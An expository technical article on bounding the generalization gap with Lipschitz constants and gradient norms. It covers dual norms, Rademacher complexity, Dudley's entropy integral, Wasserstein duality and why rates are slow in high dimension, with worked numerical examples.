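# Lipschitz and gradient-norm regularisation as bounds on the generalization gap

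## The generalization gap, Lipschitz constants and gradient norms

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on the finite sample it was trained on and its performance on new examples from the same source, which is usually worse. Statistical learning theorists try to bound this gap using the training sample and some measure of how complicated the model could have been. Lipschitz and gradient-norm regularisation use how fast the loss changes with the input as that measure, and add a term to the average training loss that penalises fast change. If the loss barely changes between neighbouring inputs, a model that does well on a training example also does well on unseen examples close to it.

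Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives the form that results of this kind take. With $n$ training examples, and under conditions on the data distribution,

$$\text{generalization gap} \;\le\; \frac{\rho_0}{\sqrt n}\,V(f) + \text{a remainder of order } \frac1n \text{ up to logarithms},$$

where $\rho_0$ is a constant and $V(f)$ is either the Lipschitz constant of the loss $f$ or the root-mean-square norm of its gradient. The proof comes in later sections. What follows defines the quantities.

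### Risk, and why the law of large numbers falls short

Each example is a pair $(x,y)$ of an input and a label, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and a loss $\ell(h(x),y)$ scores the prediction $h(x)$ against the label. The true risk $R(h)$ of a model $h$ is its expected loss on a fresh pair, and the empirical risk $R_S(h)$ is its average loss over the $n$ pairs of the sample $S$. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define the generalization gap as $R(h)-R_S(h)$, which is positive when the model does worse on new data. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use the largest absolute difference between the two risks over a set of models, which is at least as large as the gap of any model in the set.

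If we choose the model $h$ before seeing the sample, the gap is easy to control. The empirical risk is then a mean of independent draws with expectation $R(h)$, so it converges to $R(h)$ by the law of large numbers. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the two risks differ by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$, which is about 1.3% for $n=1{,}000$ examples and $\varepsilon=0.05$.

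Because training picks the model after seeing the sample, the generalization gap may not shrink as the sample grows. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey by von Luxburg and Schölkopf, gives an example. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the label is $-1$ below one half and $+1$ above. The classifier stores the label of every training input and predicts $+1$ everywhere else, so its empirical risk is zero. A new input almost never matches a stored one, so the classifier's error rate on new data is one half, and the gap is one half for any sample size.

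*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, argues that Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a learned function because the function depends on the sample. Each fixed function has a small set of misleading samples, on which its empirical and true risks are far apart, and the inequality bounds the probability of drawing one. But a learner chooses its function after the sample is drawn, so it could every time choose a function for which that sample is misleading.

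The standard repair is uniform convergence, a bound that holds for all candidate models at once and therefore for whichever one training selects. For a finite set of $N$ models, Petersen and Zech add up the $N$ failure probabilities and find that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no model in the set has a gap above

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log N+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $C$ is the width of the range of the loss. With $C=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.014 for one model and 0.023 for a thousand. A thousandfold choice costs surprisingly little, because only the logarithm of the count enters. Neural networks form infinite sets, though, and there the count needs a substitute.

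Uniform convergence is sufficient for learning but not always necessary. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) lists settings, including multiclass classification and high-dimensional linear regression, with explicit constructions where learning succeeds but uniform convergence fails. A large bound based on uniform convergence therefore does not prove that the generalization gap is large.

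### The Lipschitz constant and the gradient

The Lipschitz constant of a real-valued function $f$ is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs (strictly the supremum, since no pair need attain it):

$$L(f)=\sup_{u\ne v}\frac{|f(u)-f(v)|}{\|u-v\|}.$$

If $f$ is differentiable on an open convex set, $L(f)$ equals the supremum of its gradient norm there. We prove this first for the Euclidean norm. For any $u$ and $v$ in the set, the segment between them also lies in the set, so by the mean value theorem some point $c$ on the segment satisfies $f(v)-f(u)=\nabla f(c)\cdot(v-u)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change in $f$ is at most $\|\nabla f(c)\|\,\|v-u\|$, and hence $L(f)\le\sup\|\nabla f\|$. Conversely, for a step from any point $x$ along the gradient, the ratio of output change to step length tends to $\|\nabla f(x)\|$ as the step shrinks.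 No such ratio exceeds $L(f)$, so $\sup\|\nabla f\|\le L(f)$.

Only the first step requires convexity. For example, let the domain consist of two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 1.1 to 2, with $f=0$ on the first and $f=1$ on the second. The gradient is zero everywhere, but the function rises by 1 across a gap of 0.1, so its Lipschitz constant is 10. Luo and colleagues point out that a neural network's domain can be treated as convex, since the network accepts any input vector. However, the data often fall into separate clusters, and small gradients at every data point don't limit how much the function changes between clusters.

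Many networks use the ReLU activation $\max(0,x)$, which has no derivative at zero, so the theorem as just proved doesn't cover them. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), Jordan and Dimakis handle this by restricting the network to the segment between two inputs. The derivative along this segment exists at almost every point, and its integral equals the total change in output.

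The Lipschitz constant is a worst case over all inputs. The root-mean-square gradient norm averages over the data instead:

$$G(f)=\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

An average of squares cannot exceed the largest square, so $G(f)\le L(f)$ for every data distribution on the domain. $G(f)$ can be much smaller than $L(f)$. For example, a loss that is flat except for a stretch of slope 100 containing one data point in 10,000 has a Lipschitz constant of 100 and a root-mean-square gradient norm of 1. A sample of 1,000 points misses that stretch about nine times in ten, and the root-mean-square gradient norm over the sample is then zero. Whether a bound uses the expectation over the distribution or the average over the sample therefore matters a good deal.

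Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, treat the sample version as one case of a more general expression, the $q$-th root of the average $q$-th power of the gradient norms at the training points. Setting $q=2$ gives the root mean square, and letting $q$ go to infinity gives the largest gradient norm in the sample, which is no larger than $L(f)$. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls the same expression the total variation of the loss.

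### Dual norms

So far the length of an input change has been Euclidean. Work on adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate changes that mislead a model, often uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change in any single coordinate. A different norm for the input brings a different norm for the gradient, its dual:

$$\|g\|_*=\sup_{\|t\|\le 1} g\cdot t .$$

The dual norm $\|g\|_*$ is the most that a linear function with gradient $g$ can change over a step of length one. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, state the theorem of the previous section in this general form, $L(f)=\sup\|\nabla f\|_*$. The proof is the same, except that it uses the definition of the dual norm instead of Cauchy–Schwarz.

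*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) notes that, for $p\ge1$, the dual of $\ell_p$ is $\ell_q$ with $1/p+1/q=1$. The Euclidean norm is therefore its own dual, while $\ell_1$ (the sum of absolute values) and $\ell_\infty$ (the largest absolute value) are duals of each other. For example, the dual norm of the gradient $(3,-4)$ is 5 for $\ell_2$, 4 for $\ell_1$ and 7 for $\ell_\infty$.

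| Norm for input changes | Dual norm, for the gradient | Dual norm of $(3,-4)$ | Best step of length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | 5 | $(0.6,-0.8)$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | 7 | $(1,-1)$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 4 | $(0,-1)$ |

The function is the same in each row. The value is 7 rather than 5 because the $\ell_\infty$ step $(1,-1)$ is longer in Euclidean terms. This effect is large in high dimension. For a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, a gradient with entries of equal size has an $\ell_1$ norm about 55 times its $\ell_2$ norm. Lipschitz constants from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same norm for the input.

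### Sensitivity to the prediction, the input and the weights

The word "Lipschitz" turns up in this literature for three different properties of a loss.

The first is sensitivity to the prediction, meaning how much $\ell(h(x),y)$ changes when $h(x)$ changes and the label is fixed. It depends on the loss function and the range of predictions. For the squared loss with predictions and labels between $-1$ and $1$, the Lipschitz constant is 4. The zero-one loss, which counts errors, jumps from 0 to 1 and so has no finite constant, which is one reason theorists prefer smoother losses.

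The regularisers covered here act on the loss's sensitivity to the input. By the chain rule, the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the input is at most its constant with respect to the prediction times the Lipschitz constant of the model. Some results also let the label vary. For the absolute error $|w\cdot x-y|$ of a linear model with weight vector $w$, Gao and colleagues add the change in $y$ to the change in $x$ and obtain the constant $\max(\|w\|_*,1)$. For classification, they keep the labels fixed.

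Sensitivity to the weights is how much a model's output changes when the weights change and the input stays fixed. For a linear score $w\cdot x$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$, while the gradient with respect to $x$ is $w$. For deep networks, Petersen and Zech bound the change in output per unit change in the weights by $m(2CBd)^{k}$, where $m$ is the number of weights, $B\ge1$ their largest permitted size, $C\ge1$ the Lipschitz constant of the activation, $d$ the width of the widest layer and $k$ the number of hidden layers. Even for a tiny network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and one output, which has 231 weights counting biases, the bound is 92,400 when $B=C=1$. It does not bound the network's sensitivity to its input.

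The different Lipschitz constants are easy to confuse. Luo and colleagues summarise the theory by saying that the generalization gap grows with the Lipschitz constant of the family of models, but their main Rademacher bound uses the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the prediction. A model can have a small constant of one kind and a very large one of another.

### Covering numbers and Rademacher complexity

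The rest of the theory uses two quantities in place of the count $N$. One is the covering number of a set at scale $\varepsilon$, which is the fewest elements needed so that every member of the set lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. For example, the functions $f_w(x)=wx$, with $x$ between 0 and 1 and $w$ between $-1$ and 1, form an infinite set. Two of them, $f_w$ and $f_{w'}$, differ by at most $|w-w'|$ at any input, so the four functions with slopes $-0.75$, $-0.25$, $0.25$ and $0.75$ approximate every function in the set to within 0.25. Three functions are not enough, because each covers an interval of slopes only 0.5 wide, so the covering number at scale 0.25 is 4.

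The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of weights. With ten weights, each between $-1$ and 1, the same grid has $4^{10}$ points, a little over a million. The bounds depend on the logarithm of this count, which grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Petersen and Zech use the network's sensitivity to its weights to get from a grid of weights to a cover of the networks. If nearby weights give nearby functions, a cover of the weights yields a cover of the functions.

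Rademacher complexity measures instead how well a class of functions can follow pure noise. Give each sample point a random sign $\sigma_i$, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let the class choose the function that correlates best with the signs, and average over the signs:

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\,\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(z_i).$$

With two sample points, a class containing only the constants $+1$ and $-1$ matches the signs perfectly when they agree (correlation 1) and has correlation 0 when they differ. Averaging over the four equally likely sign patterns gives a complexity of $\tfrac12$. A single function has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce all four patterns has complexity 1 and could memorise any labels. For the two constants, the complexity drops to 0.375 with four sample points and shrinks roughly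 like $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample size $n$ grows.

For linear functions $wx$ with $|w|\le B$, the complexity is proportional to $B$, which is also the largest Lipschitz constant in the class. Luo and colleagues pass from models to losses using the contraction lemma, by which composing every model with a loss multiplies the complexity by at most the loss's Lipschitz constant with respect to the prediction.

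### A logistic model in numbers

Logistic regression with two inputs shows how far the Lipschitz constant and the gradient norm can part. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, the weight vector is $w=(3,-4)$, with Euclidean norm 5, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, where $s=y\,(w\cdot x)$ is positive when the model gets the label right. The slope of this loss in $s$ has size $1/(1+e^{s})$, which is exactly the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. Hence

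$$\|\nabla_x \ell\|_* = \frac{\|w\|_*}{1+e^{s}} .$$

The fraction approaches 1 for points that the model gets badly wrong, so the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the input is 5 in the Euclidean norm (7 for $\ell_\infty$ input changes, 4 for $\ell_1$). A lemma in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015) gives the same value by subtracting from the loss a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance that an input moves. If $\lambda\ge\|w\|_*$, no move raises the loss by more than the penalty, and if $\lambda$ is any smaller, the loss minus the penalty can grow without limit. The predicted probability is less sensitive than the loss. Luo and colleagues give the sigmoid, which turns the score into a probability, a Lipschitz constant of $\tfrac14$, so the probability changes by at most 1.25 per unit of Euclidean distance.

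Now take two points, both with label $+1$.

| | Well classified, $x=(0,-1)$ | Badly classified, $x=(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 4 | $-4$ |
| Probability of the wrong label | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Loss | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| Input gradient, $\ell_2$ norm | 0.090 | 4.91 |
| Gradient in the weights, $\ell_2$ norm | 0.018 | 0.982 |

The input gradient norm is less than a fiftieth of the Lipschitz constant at the first point and nearly equal to the constant at the second. If 99 of every 100 data points resemble the first and one resembles the second, the root-mean-square gradient norm is 0.50, and that one point contributes about 97% of the mean square.

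The Lipschitz constant and the gradient norm can move in opposite directions. Doubling the weights to $(6,-8)$ doubles the Lipschitz constant to 10. If every data point resembles the first, the root-mean-square gradient norm falls from 0.090 to 0.0034, because the model is more confident and the loss is flatter. If one point in a hundred is bad, the norm rises from 0.50 to 1.0.

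## The general argument, and bounds that hold for every Lipschitz function

The standard proof replaces the count of models with Rademacher complexity and covering numbers. The largest generalization gap in a class is on average at most twice the class's Rademacher complexity, and an integral over covering numbers bounds this complexity. We go through the proof and then apply it to all functions with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, the largest class that a Lipschitz constraint allows. In high dimension the bound shrinks extremely slowly as the sample grows, and an exact formula for the largest gap shows that a better proof could not avoid this slow rate.

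### Symmetrisation and the confidence term

Write $f(z)$ for the loss of a model on an example $z=(x,y)$, and $F$ for the class of all such losses. The quantity to bound is the largest gap in the class,

$$\Phi(S)=\sup_{f\in F}\Big(\mathbb{E}f-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i)\Big).$$

The true mean $\mathbb{E}f$ depends on the unknown distribution. Symmetrisation removes it by imagining a second sample $z_1',\dots,z_n'$ from the same distribution, often called a ghost sample. The expected average of $f$ over the ghost sample is $\mathbb{E}f$, and the supremum of an expectation is at most the expectation of the supremum, so

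$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S)\le \mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(z_i')-f(z_i)\big).$$

Since $z_i$ and $z_i'$ have the same distribution, swapping them flips the sign of the $i$-th term without changing the expectation, so we can multiply each term by a random sign $\sigma_i$. The supremum of the sum is at most the sum of two suprema, one for each sample, and the expectation of each is the Rademacher complexity. Hence $\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)$.

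This holds on average over samples, and we want it for the sample in hand. If losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes $\Phi(S)$ by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's to any function of independent variables with this property. It shows that $\Phi(S)$ exceeds its mean by more than $t=\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta/2$. The Rademacher complexity of the sample also changes by at most $1/n$ per example, so it falls more than $t$ below its own mean with probability at most $\delta/2$. Putting these together, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

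$$\text{generalization gap}\;\le\;2\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which is the form that Luo and colleagues quote. One of the three $t$'s comes from $\Phi$, and the other two come from the doubled complexity. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$ the confidence term is 0.041, whatever the class and the dimension of the inputs.

### Contraction

The class $F$ consists of losses, but a Lipschitz constraint usually applies to models. The contraction lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity of the loss class by $K$ times that of the model class, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the prediction.

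The proof replaces the loss by $K$ times the prediction, one example at a time. Fix every sign except $\sigma_n$, and let $A(h)$ be the sum over the other $n-1$ examples for the model $h$. Leaving the label out of the notation, the average over the two values of $\sigma_n$ is

$$\tfrac12\sup_{h,h'}\Big[A(h)+A(h')+\ell(h(x_n))-\ell(h'(x_n))\Big].$$

The difference between the two losses is at most $K|h(x_n)-h'(x_n)|$. Swapping $h$ and $h'$ leaves $A(h)+A(h')$ unchanged, so we can name them so that $h(x_n)\ge h'(x_n)$ and drop the absolute value. This leaves the average over $\sigma_n$ of $\sup_h[A(h)+K\sigma_n h(x_n)]$, which no longer contains the loss at the last example. Repeating the step for the other examples proves the lemma.

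The logistic loss and the hinge loss $\max(0,1-yu)$ both have $K=1$. After contraction the labels no longer matter, so covering the models as functions of the input is enough.

### Dudley's entropy integral

Take first a finite set of $N$ functions with values between $-R$ and $R$. The correlation of one function with random signs is an average of $n$ independent terms, so it is typically of size $R/\sqrt n$. A lemma of Massart shows that the expected maximum over all $N$ functions is at most $R\sqrt{2\log N/n}$. An infinite class with covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ differs from its cover by at most $\varepsilon$, so

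$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S\le \varepsilon+R\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

This bound is loose when $\varepsilon$ is small, because many members of a fine cover lie close together but the bound allows them to differ by the full range $R$.

Dudley's remedy, chaining, uses covers at the scales $R$, $R/2$, $R/4$ and so on. Each function equals a sum of small steps, from its nearest neighbour in one cover to its nearest neighbour in the next. At scale $\varepsilon$ the step has size at most $1.5\,\varepsilon$, by the triangle inequality, and the number of possible steps is at most the product of two covering numbers. The steps at that scale therefore contribute about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon/2)/n}$, with the factor $\varepsilon$ where the single cover had $R$. Adding up the scales gives an integral. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013), in *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality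 Reduction*, state it with constants:

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le\inf_{\alpha\ge0}\Big(4\alpha+12\int_\alpha^\infty\sqrt{\frac{\log N(t)}{n}}\,dt\Big).$$

The distance between two functions is their root-mean-square difference over the sample. This never exceeds their largest difference, so a cover under the largest difference is also a cover under this distance. The cut-off $\alpha$ lets us stop refining the covers once they become too large.

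Linear functions $w\cdot x$ illustrate the whole proof. Suppose that $\|w\|_2\le1$ and that all inputs lie in the unit ball of a $k$-dimensional subspace. The class then has covering number at most $(3/t)^k$, and the integral is at most $17\sqrt{k/n}$. Symmetrisation doubles this bound and the hinge loss doesn't change it, so Gottlieb and colleagues obtain a gap of at most $34\sqrt{k/n}$ plus the confidence term. For $k=10$, the first term falls to 0.1 at about 1.2 million examples. Without the constant 34, it would reach 0.1 at 1,000 examples.

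### A cover for all Lipschitz functions

Now let the class contain every $L$-Lipschitz function $f$ on the unit cube $[0,1]^d$, with distances in the Euclidean norm. Adding a constant to $f$ changes its true mean and its sample mean by the same amount, so we can assume that $f$ is zero at the origin. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, build a cover for $L=1$ as follows.

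1. Cut the cube into $m^d$ small cubes of side $1/m$. Each has diameter $\sqrt d/m$, and a 1-Lipschitz function varies by at most this much inside it.
2. Replace $f$ in each small cube by its value at the lowest corner, rounded down to a multiple of $\sqrt d/m$. The result differs from $f$ by at most $2\sqrt d/m$, which is at most $\varepsilon$ if $m\ge2\sqrt d/\varepsilon$.
3. Count the step functions that can arise. The value in the cube at the origin is zero. The values in two touching cubes differ by at most two rounding steps, so once we know one of them, the other has at most five possibilities.

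Going through the cubes in order gives at most $5^{m^d-1}$ step functions. For general $L$, dividing every function by $L$ turns a cover at scale $\varepsilon$ into a cover of the 1-Lipschitz functions at scale $\varepsilon/L$. Hence, up to a constant that depends on the dimension,

$$\log N(\varepsilon)\;\lesssim\;\Big(\frac{L}{\varepsilon}\Big)^d .$$

For $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.25$ and $d=1$, eight intervals are enough, and the cover has at most $5^7=78{,}125$ members. For $d=2$, with $m=16$, there are 256 squares and up to $5^{255}$ step functions, a number with 179 digits.

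For a model with $p$ weights, such as a neural network, the logarithm of the covering number grows, by contrast, like $p\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Halving $\varepsilon$ adds a fixed amount to this logarithm, whereas for the class of all Lipschitz functions it multiplies the logarithm by $2^d$.

### The rates, and what they mean in examples

Inserting the cover into Dudley's integral gives, up to constants,

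$$\alpha+\frac1{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^{L}\Big(\frac Lt\Big)^{d/2}dt .$$

For $d=1$ the integrand grows like $t^{-1/2}$ near zero, so we can set $\alpha=0$, and the bound is of order $L/\sqrt n$. For $d=2$ the integrand is $L/t$, whose integral diverges logarithmically at zero. Stopping the integral at $\alpha=L/\sqrt n$ gives a bound of order $L\log n/\sqrt n$. For $d\ge3$ the smallest values of $t$ contribute most to the integral. The two terms balance at $\alpha=Ln^{-1/d}$, and the bound is of order $Ln^{-1/d}$.

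The logarithmic factor for $d=2$ is slightly too large. Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády found the correct rate, $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. Chewi and colleagues present a shorter proof by Bobkov and Ledoux, which compares the Fourier coefficients of the sample with those of the population.

Ignoring constants, these rates give the following sample sizes for a gap of 0.1.

| Dimension $d$ | Rate | Examples for $L=1$ | Examples for $L=2$ |
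|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $L\,n^{-1/2}$ | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | $L\sqrt{\log n/n}$ | about 650 | about 3,200 |
| 3 | $L\,n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 10 | $L\,n^{-1/10}$ | $10^{10}$ | about $10^{13}$ |

In two dimensions, the weaker rate $\log n/\sqrt n$ falls to 0.1 at about 8,100 examples. Using a single cover instead of a chain gives only $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, which reaches 0.1 at 10,000 examples for $d=2$ and $10^{12}$ for $d=10$. Chaining reduces the number for ten dimensions by a factor of 100, to ten billion. For the small colour images of 3,072 numbers, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996 at 50,000 examples and 0.991 at a trillion.

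### The largest gap is a Wasserstein distance

These figures are upper bounds, and upper bounds can be loose. For Lipschitz functions, though, we can calculate the largest gap exactly, using a distance between probability distributions. The Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$ is

$$W_1(P,Q)=\min\ \mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|,$$

where the minimum runs over all ways of drawing $X$ and $Y$ jointly such that $X$ has distribution $P$ and $Y$ has distribution $Q$. Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization*, describe the two distributions as piles of dirt. A joint distribution is then a plan for moving one pile into the shape of the other, and $W_1$ is the average distance under the cheapest plan.

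Kantorovich duality expresses the same number through functions instead of plans:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{L(f)\le1}\big(\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f\big).$$

One direction has a short proof. For any plan, $\mathbb{E}_Pf-\mathbb{E}_Qf=\mathbb{E}[f(X)-f(Y)]$, and for a 1-Lipschitz $f$ this is at most $\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|$. Since this holds for every plan, $\mathbb{E}_Pf-\mathbb{E}_Qf$ is at most the infimum of $\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|$ over all plans.

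For the converse, Chewi and colleagues start from a general theorem of optimal transport, which states that the smallest average distance $\|x-y\|$ over all transport plans between $P$ and $Q$ equals the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_Pf+\mathbb{E}_Qg$ over pairs of functions with $f(x)+g(y)\le\|x-y\|$ everywhere. Given $f$, the best choice of $g$ is $g(y)=\inf_x\{\|x-y\|-f(x)\}$, which is 1-Lipschitz because it is an infimum of 1-Lipschitz functions. Given this $g$, the best choice of $f$ is $-g$. The pair therefore reduces to a single 1-Lipschitz function and its negative, which gives the formula above.

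Now let $P$ be the population and $P_n$ the sample, with mass $1/n$ on each example. For functions with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, the duality becomes

$$\sup_{L(f)\le L}\Big(\mathbb{E}f-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nf(x_i)\Big)=L\,W_1(P,P_n).$$

For example, suppose the inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a sample of ten contains seven ones. Turning the sample distribution into the population distribution requires moving 0.2 of the mass a distance of 1, so $W_1=0.2$. The function $f(x)=1-x$ has true mean 0.5 and sample mean 0.3, so its gap is 0.2, the largest possible for a 1-Lipschitz function.

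The transport picture also explains why two dimensions are the dividing line. If the population is uniform and the cube is cut into $m^d$ cells of side $1/m$, the fraction of the sample in one cell deviates from its expected value by about $m^{-d/2}/\sqrt n$, so the total excess over all cells is about $m^{d/2}/\sqrt n$. Moving this excess to neighbouring cells, a distance of about $1/m$, adds about $m^{d/2-1}/\sqrt n$ to the transport distance. In one dimension, the coarse irregularities contribute most. In three or more, the fine ones do, down to cells that hold about one example each. In two dimensions, every scale contributes equally, and the logarithm comes from the number of scales.

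### Why the slow rate is unavoidable

To prove that the largest gap really is of order $n^{-1/d}$, we need only one function with a gap of that order for each sample. Chewi and colleagues use the distance to the nearest training input, $f_S(x)=\min_i\|x-x_i\|$, which is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality. It arises as a loss if all labels are 0, the loss is the absolute error, and the model predicts $f_S(x)$. The model's empirical risk is zero, so the gap equals its true risk, which is the average distance from a new input to the nearest training input.

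A count of volumes bounds that distance from below. Let the population be uniform on the cube, and let $V_d$ be the volume of the unit ball. Balls of radius $t$ around the $n$ training inputs fill at most $nV_dt^d$ of the cube, so a new input lies further than $t$ from all of them with probability at least $1-nV_dt^d$. Integrating over $t$ up to the radius at which this expression reaches zero gives

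$$\mathbb{E}f_S(x)\;\ge\;\frac{d}{d+1}\,(nV_d)^{-1/d}.$$

For $d=10$ the right-hand side is $0.83\,n^{-1/10}$. Even if we could choose the training inputs freely, we would need at least 1.5 billion of them to bring the largest gap down to 0.1. The estimate of ten billion, which ignored constants, is within a factor of seven of this.

Using the data more cleverly doesn't help in general either. Chewi and colleagues prove that when $d\ge3$ and $n\ge8$, for any method of estimating a distribution from $n$ examples, there is a distribution on the cube whose expected Wasserstein distance from the estimate is at least $(2n)^{-1/d}/16$. Better estimates are possible when the population density is smooth, but smoothness doesn't help the empirical risk, because the volume count applies even to the uniform density.

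The rate applies to the class of all Lipschitz functions, and smaller classes of them can have much faster rates, as the linear functions above do.

### Data of low intrinsic dimension

The cover of the cube assigns a value to every small cell, including cells where data never occur. If the data lie on a curve or surface inside the cube, we need values only near that set. The 2017 paper *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures in Wasserstein distance* traces this observation to Dudley's work in the 1960s, where the rate for $W_1$ depends on the covering number of the set containing the data.

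Von Luxburg and Bousquet developed a theory of classification with Lipschitz functions in 2004. Inputs can come from any space with a distance, and the sign of a Lipschitz function gives the predicted class. With labels $+1$ and $-1$, an $L$-Lipschitz function can fit the sample exactly if inputs with different labels are at least $2/L$ apart. Their paper also contains a version of Dudley's integral, which *Sharp Convergence Rates for Empirical Optimal Transport with Smooth Costs* (2021) cites for its own bounds.

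Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer extended this theory with the doubling dimension. The doubling dimension of a set is the smallest $D$ such that $2^D$ balls of half the radius cover any ball in the set. For $d$-dimensional Euclidean space, $D$ is at most a constant times $d$, and for a smooth curve it is small however many coordinates the surrounding space has. Halving the radius repeatedly shows that a set of diameter $\Delta$ has covering number at most $(2\Delta/\varepsilon)^D$.

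One rounded value per ball is enough to approximate a Lipschitz function, so $D$ replaces $d$ in the entropy of the class, up to a logarithmic factor. For $D>2$ the rate becomes roughly $L\Delta\,n^{-1/D}$. With $D=5$ and $L\Delta=1$, a gap of 0.1 requires about 100,000 examples, again ignoring constants and logarithms, even if each input has 3,072 coordinates.

Real data rarely lie exactly on a low-dimensional set, so Gottlieb and colleagues allow the training inputs to lie near such a set, at an average distance $\eta$. Moving the inputs onto the set changes the sample average of an $L$-Lipschitz function by at most $L\eta$, and the same calculation with random signs shows that the Rademacher complexity also changes by at most $L\eta$. A lower-dimensional approximation improves the rate but usually increases $\eta$, so the best compromise depends on the sample. The extra $L\eta$ does not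 shrink with $n$, but for linear functions the corresponding term in the bound on the gap is $2\sqrt{\eta/n}$, where $\eta$ is now the average squared distance from a subspace.

### Is the gap proportional to the Lipschitz constant?

Luo and colleagues summarise the gap as proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the family of models. This is exactly true of the largest gap over all $L$-Lipschitz functions, which by duality is, for a given sample, $L$ times a number that does not depend on the model.

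For a single model, $L\,W_1(P,P_n)$ is only an upper bound on the generalization gap. With ten billion training examples distributed uniformly on the ten-dimensional unit cube, the distance to the nearest training input has a gap of at least 0.083, while the first coordinate, $f(x)=x_1$, has a gap of about 0.000003 in either direction. Both functions have Lipschitz constant 1, so the bound is the same for both, even though their gaps differ by a factor of nearly 30,000.

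The proportionality to $L$ is also not exact for the class if losses must stay between 0 and 1, as they do in the confidence term. The gap then cannot exceed 1, however large $L$ is. In one dimension, Dudley's integral then runs only up to 1, and for $L\ge1$ it gives a bound of order $\sqrt{L/n}$, so quadrupling $L$ doubles the bound.

Doubling $L$ while keeping $Ln^{-1/d}$ fixed requires $2^d$ times as many examples, as the last row of the table shows. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013), also by Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, gives a bound with the same power for a different measure of complexity, the fat-shattering dimension. This is the largest number of points on which a class can produce every pattern of labels with a margin $\gamma$. For $L$-Lipschitz functions on a set of diameter $\Delta$, it is at most $(L\Delta/\gamma)^D$.

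Luo and colleagues' derivation of their summary does not settle the matter. They bound the Rademacher complexity by $\sqrt2\,K$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of an input, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant, and conclude that the gap is of order $K$. This bound does not include the sample size. A bound of order $K$ follows without learning theory, since a $K$-Lipschitz function on a set of diameter $\Delta$ varies by at most $K\Delta$, so its training and population means cannot differ by more than that. The derivation also applies to one function composed with the identity map, and the Rademacher complexity of a single function is zero.

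In informative bounds, the Lipschitz constant multiplies a distance that depends on the data or the training algorithm. *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the mean squared test error of networks with zero training error by $C^2$ times the mean squared distance from each test example to the nearest training example. Here $C$ is the larger of 1 and the Lipschitz constant of the layers after the first. The distance includes the labels and is measured after multiplying the inputs by the first weight matrix. Zhang and colleagues instead multiply a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights by the average Wasserstein distance that the distribution of learned weights moves when a single training example is fixed. Their bound on the expected gap is small in any input dimension if no single example has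 much effect on the learned weights.

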